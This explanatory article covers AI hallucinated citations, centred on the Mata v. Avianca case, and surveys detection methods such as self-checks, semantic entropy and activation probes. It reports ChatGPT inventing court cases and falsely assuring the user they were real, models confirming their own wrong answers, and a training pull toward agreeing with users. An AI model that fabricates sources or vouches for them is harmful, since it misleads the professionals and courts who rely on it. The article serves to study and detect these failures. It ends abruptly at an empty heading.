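# Detecting False and Fabricated Information with AI: What It Can Do for Lawyers, Doctors and Other Professionals

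## What counts as false information, and why professionals meet it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text on almost any subject, and some of it is false. They sometimes cite court cases and articles that do not exist. A *fabrication* is an invented source, quotation or fact presented as real; when a model produces one, people often call it a hallucination. A *misrepresentation* is a real source cited for something it does not say. Both matter most to people who sign their work, such as lawyers, doctors, scholars and consultants, because they are responsible for any false statement in it, no matter who or what wrote it. Models can also help find these errors, in their own output and in other people's documents, and researchers have begun to measure how well they do it.

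### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known example comes from a federal court in Manhattan. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because it missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that limit. His firm's research database had limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

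In his June 2023 ruling on the lawyers' conduct in *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel described the prompts Schwartz gave ChatGPT. Schwartz first told it to argue that the defendant's bankruptcy paused the deadline for suing. ChatGPT gave a general answer supporting that position but cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and "more cases". In Castel's words, "the chatbot complied by making them up." Six of the decisions submitted to the court did not exist. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a panel of judges, a docket number and a discussion of the exact point Schwartz needed.

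Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and Castel ordered copies. The response had eight attachments. In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, Willison noticed that the first five were scanned screenshots of ChatGPT, because the arrow button was still visible in the images.

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it replied that it was and that the two big commercial legal databases, Westlaw and LexisNexis, carried it. He later gave conflicting accounts of when he asked and whether the answer misled him. In May 2023 he offered screenshots of the exchange as evidence that ChatGPT had assured him its cases were reliable. In June he said he had asked only after the judge's order of 4 May, when he already suspected the truth, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Judge Castel held the contradiction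 against him. Schwartz had also looked for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it, but he said he "just never thought it could be made up."

### How a model comes to invent a citation

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which engineers run the model on an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more likely each time. The model does not look up any information during this process. Many products now add a search step, called retrieval, that fetches documents before the model answers, but the one Schwartz used did not.

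The citation he got, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), refers to volume 925 of the third series of the Federal Reporter, page 1339, and a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit in 2019. Legal text is full of citations in this format, so a model learns the format very well. It is much harder to learn which numbers belong to which parties, especially for an obscure case, which appears in the training text perhaps a handful of times, while a landmark case appears again and again. When the model has learned little about a particular case, it is still likely to produce a citation in the right form, with a believable surname, a real airline and a volume number that suits the year.

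That is roughly what *Varghese* was made of. Two of its three judges really sit on the Eleventh Circuit. The docket number is real but belongs to another case, and the reporter citation leads to *J.D. v. Azar*, a case from a different court. A model fills in details that a person who half remembers a case would usually leave out or admit to not knowing. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) summarises an argument by Kalai and colleagues that training and evaluation encourage this by rewarding a guess over an admission of doubt.

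The fabricated *Varghese* decision begins as a claim over a man's death and turns into a complaint by a man whom the airline had refused to board. Castel called it "legal gibberish" at the hearing. Readers who trust a source tend to explain away such inconsistencies. Schwartz said he had thought that the excerpts came from different parts of the decision (Fortune, 2023).

### Where the falsehood gets in

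Schwartz got his false cases from an AI model's answer, and professionals can get such answers without opening a chatbot. In 2026, a senior crown prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian story saying that the precedent was understood to have come from an AI response in an internet search.

Professionals also meet false information in text that someone else wrote with AI. Peter LoDuca signed the Avianca brief without having used AI himself. He checked it for style and trusted his colleague Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than twenty-five years. Published reports and papers can contain fabrications too. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*, described AI hallucinations in a report from one of the largest consulting firms, the kind of document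 that other consultants cite. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and put the number of invented ones at no fewer than 146,932 for 2025 alone. A doctor or scholar who copies one of these invented references passes on a fabrication without having used AI.

Witness evidence can also contain false information. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), a summary of another Guardian story, describes a police officer who uploaded a transcript of interviews to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a victim's statement that would make a judge weep. A court reads such a statement as the victim's own account. Even decision-makers can introduce false information. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions on AI hallucinations. It includes an arbitrator's award that a Quebec court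 annulled in April 2026 because it relied on non-existent authorities.

The last way false information gets in is through what people give the model. If a lawyer asks for a summary of an opponent's brief that contains a false citation, the summary can repeat it. A user can also ask a question based on a mistaken idea of the law, and the model may build its answer on that mistake. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper on people who go to court without a lawyer, identifies this as the most worrying and probably the most likely outcome. Schwartz's prompts had this flaw because they asked for cases in which bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, which assumed that such cases existed.

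### Five kinds of citation error

"Fake citation" covers several faults, and a check that catches one can miss another. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the errors found in real US court filings into five kinds. The table gives an example of each, three from filings and two (the wrong page and the altered quotation) from test material built for the study. The right-hand column shows the same fault in medicine or scholarship. A *pinpoint citation* names the exact page or paragraph relied on, and a *holding* is the point of law that a court decided.

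| Error | Example in law | Counterpart in medicine or scholarship |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | A plaintiff without a lawyer cites "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)"; there is no such case | A reference to an article that no journal published |
| Mismatched name | A lawyer cites *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | A real article title with the database number of another article |
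| Wrong pinpoint page | 830 F.3d at 511, where the passage is at 514 | A dose credited to the wrong table of a prescribing guideline |
| Altered quotation | "falls within those carve-outs" becomes "resides within those exclusions" | A sentence from a trial report, reworded but still in quotation marks |
| Misstated holding | A lawyer cites *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule on what a defamation plaintiff must prove; the decision contains no such rule | A trial that measured only blood pressure, cited as proof that a drug prevents deaths |

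Looking up a case by its number is usually enough to show that it doesn't exist or that the name doesn't match. Detecting an altered quotation requires the full text of the decision, and detecting a wrong page reference requires a copy with the official page numbers, which free databases often lack. To detect a misstated holding, someone has to read and understand the case.

Filings often mix these faults. The invented *Varghese* opinion cited a real decision, *In re Rimstat*, on the effect of bankruptcy, but that decision concerns penalties for lawyers' misconduct. The opinion also attributed an invented quotation to a real Supreme Court ruling. The subtler faults are common in recorded cases. By Demir's count from Charlotin's database in October 2026, 933 of 2,203 court matters involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes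 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit as saying that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of law.

*How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) adds another kind of bad citation to the list, a real case that is correctly described but that a later court has overturned. In medicine, the equivalent would be a retracted trial or a guideline that its publisher has replaced.

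### How often models fabricate citations

Liu and colleagues also measured how the problem changed across eight generations of ChatGPT, from the first GPT-3.5 model to GPT-5.1 of late 2025. They gave the models 92 prompts, each asking for a legal document like those in which courts had found invented citations. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers looked up every one in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name did not match the reference. They did not count altered quotations or misstated holdings, so the total number of errors could be higher.

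Early GPT-3.5 models fabricated around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Liu and colleagues found the difference between those last two rates statistically significant (p = 0.001). If errors are independent, a document with twenty citations has about a one in five chance of containing at least one fabrication at the 1.23% rate, and about a three in four chance at 6.57%.

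All eight were the default models for people using ChatGPT without paying, so the results are a better guide to what a litigant without a lawyer is likely to meet than to how the strongest model on sale at the time would perform. The newer models also made more work for anyone checking, because they put more citations into each document and cited less familiar cases. The typical case that GPT-3.5 cited had itself been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 for one of the GPT-4o models.

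GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and results on later models look very different. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of questions on Thai law, counted how often 33 models cited a law or section that does not exist. Working without search, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and made up none of them. Gemini 4 Argon made up one of 3,692, and Claude Fable 5.2 made up one of 4,940. The rate was 0.2% for both GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5, but 14.9% for GLM 5.3 Flash and 11.1% for a version of it with extra legal training.

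These numbers do not apply directly to American case law. A country's statutes are far fewer than the millions of reported US decisions, and a section counted as real here if it existed, even if it was irrelevant to the question. Still, the results weaken the conclusion of Liu and colleagues that better models will not solve the problem. The best models have come close to solving plain fabrication, at least in this setting. Differences between models are now the larger concern, because someone reading another person's document seldom knows which model wrote it.

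### How many reach a court

Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases at the latest count, reported on 23 November by Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Eleven months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712. The database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. It covers cases that led to warnings as well as penalties.

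Vaquill, a legal data company, went through the 1,492 US entries on 12 October 2026 and found that most, 885, came from people representing themselves, while 587 involved lawyers. Most of the lawyers' entries don't include the name of the tool. Among those that do, ChatGPT is the most common, but about thirty to forty list a product sold to the legal profession.

The number of new cases may have stopped growing. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and he credits most of the decline to better models and tools. But cases reach the database late. Besides these 1,390 cases, it holds 944 from before 2026, though it held only 712 in total at the end of December 2025, so more than 200 older cases were added afterwards. Late entries will probably raise the recent quarterly counts too, and could erase a good part of the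 drop from 462 to 376.

The total is tiny compared with the volume of litigation. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, which sells software to law firms, compared an earlier US count of about 955 with roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, or one in 41,000. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." But nobody knows how many of those 40 million cases involved AI, and the database includes only errors that somebody caught and a judge wrote about. Yin's audit of scientific papers, by contrast, checked the references themselves and found hundreds of thousands of fabrications.

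### Measuring a checker

A few terms describe how well software finds these errors. Suppose a law firm runs a checker over 200 citations, of which 10 are false. The *base rate*, the share of items that are false before any checking, is 5%. The checker flags 27 citations, of which 8 are false and 19 are correct.

*Recall* is the share of real errors that the checker flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are real errors, here 8 of 27, or about 30%. The *false positive rate* is the share of correct items that it flags, here 19 of 190, or 10%. The checker passed 173 citations, including two false ones that a busy lawyer will file.

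Precision depends heavily on the base rate of errors. If half of 200 citations are false, the same checker flags 80 bad ones and 10 good ones, for a precision of 89%. Test sets often contain far more errors than ordinary work does. Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of the excerpts in their trial of citation-checking agents, and they note that this does not reflect the real rate. As models improve and produce fewer false citations, the checker's precision falls. If only 0.2% of citations are false, a checker with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate raises about sixty false alarms for every real error it finds.

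## Asking a model whether a statement is true

When Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, he was using the easiest check there is. Researchers call it a *self-check*: a model judges the truth of its own output while working *closed-book*, with no search or documents to draw on. ChatGPT wrongly said the case was real. Asking the program that had just invented it was still reasonable, because writing a statement and judging one are different tasks, and models are often noticeably better at judging.

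### Why judging can be easier than writing

A model has to pick one date out of 365 to state somebody's birthday, but it only has to choose between yes and no to judge a date that someone else proposes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) built a theorem on this difference in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They reason that a model that reliably writes valid statements must in effect be able to tell valid statements from invalid ones, so writing valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them.

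The theorem compares two error rates. The writing error rate is the share of false statements in what the model produces. The judging error rate comes from an imaginary test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors, picked at random from all the plausible errors there are. Nobody asks the model anything in this test. Kalai and colleagues look at the probability it gives to each statement and treat the statement as "judged valid" if that probability is higher than 1 divided by the number of possible errors. They then prove that

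writing error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid answers, |E| is the number of wrong ones and δ (delta) is a measure of poor *calibration*. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Here δ is the gap between the share of the model's own output that clears the probability cut-off and the share of genuine text that clears it.

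A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong answers, |V|/|E|, is about 0.5%. If a model misjudges 10% of the test and δ is 1%, at least 18.5% of its answers about birthdays are wrong (2 × 10 − 0.5 − 1). A model with no information about a birthday spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates. No date clears the cut-off, so the model rejects everything, including the true dates, and gets half the test wrong. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 99.5% for the answers it writes, which is very close to the real rate of 99.7% (364 in 365).

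The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors; with errors in it, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to do worse. The bound is also weak unless δ is small. Kalai and colleagues show why δ is usually small in a *base model*, one that has only learned to predict text. Companies train base models further to make chatbots, which can worsen the calibration and so increase δ. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never writes a falsehood, and this is consistent with the bound because its δ is large. So the theorem does not show that fabrication is inevitable in a finished product.

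A related result applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Citations of obscure court decisions are also facts of this kind.

All this would have helped Schwartz less than it seems, because a model that is good at judging falsehoods in general can still be poor at judging its own. The inequality implies that a model which writes falsehoods 10% of the time misjudges no more than about 6% of the statements in the test. But the test uses random errors, whereas ChatGPT produced *Varghese* because its parts had a fairly high probability, and the test counts high-probability statements as "valid".

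### Teaching models invented facts

The theorem doesn't show how the difference between writing and judging arises in practice. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied this difference, which researchers call the *generation-verification gap*, by teaching models 150 invented facts that the models couldn't have learned before. The facts were about politics, medicine, religion, science and society. One was that something called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The researchers wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight open models on them. The models came from four families (Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama) and had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

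Throughout training, the researchers repeatedly asked the model what cures the disease, whether Hoibalbali cures it, and whether some wrong substance does. None of these questions appeared in the training text.

The models learned to recognise the correct cure before they learned to name it. For part of training, they could judge whether a proposed cure was correct well above chance but could almost never name the cure themselves. More training usually closed this gap, but not in the smallest Phi model. The researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts to see what they would forget. The models' ability to name the cure collapsed quickly, while their ability to recognise it declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point, particularly in the larger models.

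In the last phase, Davidson and colleagues changed the answers and trained the models on the new versions. The models switched almost completely to the new answer on open questions, but when asked to verify a statement, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. The new text contained no statement that the old answer had become wrong, and real updates rarely contain one either. A new prescribing guideline, for example, gives the new dose but doesn't usually list every old dose as an error.

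This is the study's most worrying result for professionals. A doctor who asks "Is the dose 10 mg?" may get a yes for a dose removed from the guideline last year, and a lawyer may get a yes for a rule that a court has since overturned. Open questions such as "What is the dose?" worked better for finding out what had changed, at least in this experiment.

### How good a verifier has to be

A checker that calls every citation real will be right 95% of the time if 5% of the citations are false. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score of this lazy strategy. If α is the base rate of false statements, their formula amounts to

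usefulness = (1 − α) × (share of true statements accepted) + α × (share of false statements rejected) − max(α, 1 − α)

The last term is the score for always giving the commoner verdict. A result above zero means that the verifier beats it.

When half of the citations are false, the checker with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.35, which is comfortably above zero. At a base rate of 5%, it scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.8 − 0.95, or −0.055, so by this measure a law firm would do better to accept every citation unchecked. But the formula counts both kinds of mistake equally, and filing one fake case is far worse than looking up a few real ones, so no sensible firm would do that. The formula is still a good test of any claim that a checker is "90% accurate".

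Davidson and colleagues also ran a natural experiment on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, then the flagship models of OpenAI and Google. They couldn't control what these models were trained on, so they chose facts that people write about more or less often: closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024. The same pattern appeared. For the least covered facts, the models could neither state the answer nor judge whether a given answer was true. With more coverage they could judge an answer but not reliably state it, and with the most coverage they could do both. They could not do both for lottery numbers from any year.

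The gap can help settle disagreements. Suppose two people disagree about the score of a 2013 NBA game and one of them is right. Asked for the score, GPT-5.4 gave the correct one about half the time. Asked to verify a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If the two people submit their scores separately, GPT-5.4 accepts only the correct one 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time (0.20 × 0.12). When it accepts only one score, that score is therefore nearly always correct. Otherwise it accepts both or neither, and the two people know to look the score up.

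Letting the models reason for longer hardly changed their overall accuracy, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements. Smaller versions of the same models had a wider gap and were worse at verifying. The smallest, GPT-5.4 Nano, rarely knew the less covered facts and sensibly declined most questions about them, but it was less cautious when asked to verify them. Using a small model for checking therefore looks like a poor way to save money.

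These models also had the old-answer problem. The researchers asked them whether a song had held a certain place in the Billboard Hot 100 chart in a certain week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that place a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten.

### Direct and indirect questions

The simplest method is to show the model a statement and ask whether it is true. Anyone with a chatbot can do this, and the model only has to generate one short answer. A refined version, which researchers call P(True), uses the probability that the model assigns to the word "True" as a score, instead of a yes or no. Ordinary chat windows don't show token probabilities, but a user without access to them can ask the question ten times in fresh conversations and count the yes answers.

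*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) compares asking a model whether a reference exists with asking it an open question, "Who wrote this?", several times. The idea comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask them to describe what the suspect was holding, instead of asking whether it was a gun. If the paper was in the model's training data, the model should name the same authors each time. If the model invented the title, it will probably have to invent the authors too, and may give different ones each time.

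The researchers asked six models for five references on each of 200 topics in computer science, which gave them 1,000 titles per model. They labelled a title as hallucinated if a Bing search for the exact title found nothing. Four experts who checked a sample of 100 titles by hand agreed with the labels on at least 99 of them.

For the direct method, the researchers asked the model whether each title existed, using three wordings and collecting ten answers to each. For the indirect method, they asked it to list each title's authors in three separate sessions. The same model then estimated the percentage overlap between pairs of lists, and the average became the title's score.

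Researchers compare detectors by their AUROC (or AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen false item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With GPT-4, the indirect method scored 0.878, about the same as the plainest direct question at 0.887. The indirect method did better with ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and averaging the two methods gave the best results for every model.

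Both methods tended to miss invented titles that sound plausible. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. When asked three times who wrote it, the model named Hillier and Lieberman each time, because they wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The indirect method also wrongly flagged real papers when a model could recognise the title but not name the authors.

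The experiment cost $412, including about $74 to run GPT-4 on 1,000 titles, or about seven cents each. Agrawal and colleagues called their methods "impractically expensive", which is true if a chatbot has to run them on everything it writes, but a lawyer checking twenty citations at the GPT-4 rate would pay about $1.50.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles and ChatGPT 59.6%, whereas the best models in the Thai law test of 2026 invented almost none of the sections they cited. An AUROC of 0.88 is respectable when half of the references are fake, but when almost none are, nearly all the alarms would be false. Agrawal and colleagues also conceded that searching a publication index is better if the only aim is to detect fake references. The author question is still worth knowing for material that no index covers, such as an unpublished report.

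### Comparing repeated answers

The software that runs a language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The right date is in the autumn, but even someone who didn't know that could tell that at least two of the answers were wrong, because all three differ.

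SelfCheckGPT, a method that Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, applies this idea to longer texts. The user has the model answer the same prompt several more times and compares each sentence of the original answer with the new answers. Sentences that the new answers contradict are suspect. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) lists several ways to make the comparison, from counting shared word sequences to asking questions about the text. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) used a version based on natural-language inference, in which a separate model judges whether one passage supports or contradicts another, because it outperformed the others. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it works with any commercial chatbot, but the user pays for every extra answer.

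A simpler version also works on much newer models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested it on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; if not, it declined to answer. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, because sometimes their first answer was right and their second was different. This lowers their scores on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, but for someone who has to sign the result, having fewer false answers is worth losing a few correct ones.

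### Semantic entropy

Counting disagreements is hard because a model can express one answer in many ways. "The Eleventh Circuit" and "the federal appeals court in Atlanta" name the same court but share no important words. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that measures disagreement between meanings, which became the standard comparison for new detectors.

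It has three steps. The model answers the same question several times, often ten. A natural-language inference model then compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. Finally, a formula turns the sizes of the groups into a single number:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is each group's share of the probability, and Σ means adding up the results for all groups. In the simplest version, p is the group's share of the answers.

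Suppose a lawyer asks a model ten times which court decided a certain case. Four answers name the Eleventh Circuit, three the Second, two the Ninth and one the Fifth.

| Group | p | −p × ln p |
|---|---|---|
| Eleventh Circuit | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| Second Circuit | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Ninth Circuit | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Fifth Circuit | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.28 |

The entropy is about 1.28 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten answers that all differed would give 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers. Nine answers for one court and one for another would give 0.33. The user must choose a threshold above which an answer counts as suspect. A lower threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

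If all ten answers name the Eleventh Circuit, p is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the entropy is 0. This is the best possible score, even if the Eleventh Circuit did not decide the case. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. They aimed to detect what they called *confabulations*, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that another attempt would probably produce a different answer.

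High entropy can also mislead. The request "Name a case on the two-year limit" has many correct answers, so a model that named a different real case in each of ten answers would get the worst possible score. The method therefore suits questions with one right answer.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 review, recommended semantic entropy as a safety gate for medical work because it needs no retraining and works with different models. Using it to stop some bad answers is reasonable, but a hospital would be misusing it if it skipped other checks because a score was low.

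In long answers, an invented claim can also be harder to detect when it follows another one. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined invented claims in long answers from four small Qwen models and compared those that began a run of fabrications with those that came straight after another. The score was 28% to 34% lower for the follow-on claims, which were nearly four times as common (10,900 against 2,858). This is probably because an invented detail becomes part of the text that the model continues. Once a fictional case has a name and a court, the model can easily add a matching panel of judges, with little uncertainty left to measure. After one flagged claim in a long answer, it makes sense to distrust the claims that follow it, even those with low scores.

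### How researchers scored the detectors

To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, but checking thousands by hand is slow. As a shortcut, many studies used a score called ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. These studies counted an answer as a hallucination if it scored below 0.3.

ROUGE can easily give a correct answer a low score. Suppose the reference answer is "Castel" and the model writes "The judge in that matter was P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan". The reply is correct, but only one of its fifteen words matches, so it scores about 0.13. Because extra words lower the score, a detector that responded only to length could appear to detect falsehoods.

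*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested detectors on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and scored them twice, once with ROUGE and once with GPT-4o mini as the judge of which answers were correct. *Perplexity*, a measure of how improbable the model's words were by its own estimate, had the largest drop. On one set of questions from Google users, its AUROC for Mistral fell from 0.852 with ROUGE to 0.584 with GPT-4o mini, which is not far from guessing. Semantic entropy fell from 0.836 to 0.729 on the same questions. Averaged over three sets of questions, it fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and barely changed for Llama (0.751 to 0.760), which made it the steadiest of the methods.

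The study then tried a simple detector that used the average length of several answers to each question as the score, on the theory that wrong answers tend to be longer. With a few example answers in the prompt, this detector reached 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral. Semantic entropy, which involves generating ten answers and comparing them with each other, was a fairly small improvement, at 0.773 and 0.732.

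GPT-4o mini is an imperfect judge too. In a sample of 200 answers, chosen to include many disputed ones, human readers agreed with about 74% of its verdicts that an answer was wrong, compared with 40% of ROUGE's. Both tested models were small, and newer ones may behave differently. Even so, published scores from before 2025 that rely on word overlap deserve strong skepticism, and a vendor who quotes one should be able to explain who or what decided which answers were false.

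### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called *activations*, can contain information about an answer that doesn't appear in the text. Researchers collect answers they already know to be right or wrong, record the activations for each, and train a small program, called a *probe*, to tell the two groups apart. The probe can then score new answers.

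A trained probe takes little computing power to run because it needs only one pass through the model and no extra answers. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy without the repeated sampling, and newer ones designed for long texts. A probe needs access to the model's internals, so a law firm can build one for an open model on its own computers, but for a commercial chatbot, only the company that runs the model could build one.

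People can also easily misunderstand what a probe detects. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on 7,227 trivia questions. Gemma answered each question and stated how confident it was. The researchers then showed Gemma its answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and let Gemma answer again.

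Gemma answered 75.5% of the questions correctly at the first attempt. When it checked its answers, it confirmed 98% of the correct ones, but also 68% of the wrong ones. For every hundred answers, it would flag about nine as wrong, and about eight of those flags would be justified, so a flag is worth taking seriously. It would also miss about seventeen wrong answers, so its approval means very little. By the formula of Davidson and colleagues, Gemma's checking is only about six percentage points better than calling every answer correct. When given a second attempt at the questions, Gemma raised its score to 79.2%.

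The probe read the model's activations only at the line break right after the answer, before any request to check its work appeared. Kumaran and colleagues compared the probe with the confidence Gemma stated in words. The table gives the AUROC of each for two predictions about Gemma's wrong answers.

| Prediction | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Will Gemma admit that this answer is wrong? | 0.737 | 0.958 |
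| If Gemma changes this answer, will the new one be right? | 0.524 | 0.614 |

The probe's score of 0.958 is high, but it measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, not how well it detects falsehoods. A probe that predicted the verdict perfectly would label as correct the same 68% of wrong answers that Gemma does. Stated confidence predicted whether the first answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.74, and the token probabilities did about as well at 0.76.

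More surprisingly, the second row of the table shows that once Gemma had decided to change an answer, its stated confidence barely predicted whether the change would help. The probe did a little better than chance, at 0.614, which suggests that the activations contain some information about whether the model has the right answer available. The equivalent probe in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, reached 0.774. Such probes might one day help software decide when a second attempt is worthwhile, but Gemma's score is too low to rely on.

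The researchers also tested whether the model uses this signal. They scrambled the answer as the model processed it, which almost eliminated its ability to spot errors. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back about three quarters of that ability. So Gemma has computed at least part of its judgment by the time the answer ends, and the question "Is this correct?" mostly prompts it to report that existing result.

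### Errors that repeat

Ten identical false answers have an entropy of 0, and such cases are not rare. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, had models answer trivia and science questions once in the normal way and fifteen more times with some randomness. They called an error *self-consistent* if all sixteen answers were wrong and meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many self-consistent errors, and sometimes slightly more. So as models improve, self-consistent errors, which repeated sampling cannot catch, make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

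Tan and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on both kinds of error. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the models and the two sets of questions. Each probe in the table was trained on questions from the same set it was tested on.

| Method | What it needs | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Token probabilities | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
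| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | Activations and labelled answers | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe with a second model | The same from two models | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy mostly scored below 0.5 on the errors that repeat, which is worse than guessing. These errors all have an entropy of about 0, while some correct answers vary a little, so the method ranks the errors as more trustworthy than those answers. Asking the model directly worked better. Probes worked best, but they were less accurate on subjects they hadn't been trained on, so a probe trained on trivia may work poorly on case law.

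Rewording a question sometimes helps when repeating it doesn't. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when the question is reworded, which it calls semantic illusions, from errors that persist through every rewording, which it calls confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues used "confabulations" differently, for errors that change from one attempt to the next, so anyone who reads that a product "detects confabulations" should ask which kind the seller means.

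Checking answers with a different model appears to be a stronger remedy, as the bottom row of the table shows. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore fed each answer to a second model and trained another probe on that model's activations. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters improved the results, and their tests suggest that a large one from a different family helps most.

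Most professionals can't run probes, but they can put a question to another company's chatbot. Tan and colleagues did not test this simpler version. The small overlap between models suggests that it would expose many repeated errors, but agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it may seem. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3 on share prices. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as expected by chance. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so two models can learn the same mistake if many websites have copied it.

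## Why models accept their own mistakes

Asking a model to check its own answer often adds little. Gemma 3, for example, confirmed 68% of its own wrong trivia answers. One likely cause is that the check relies on the same training as the answer, so a fact the model learned wrongly is still wrong the second time. Seeing the first answer can also bias the model towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The model may also be inclined to agree, because companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like being agreed with.

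### Checking answers about medical images

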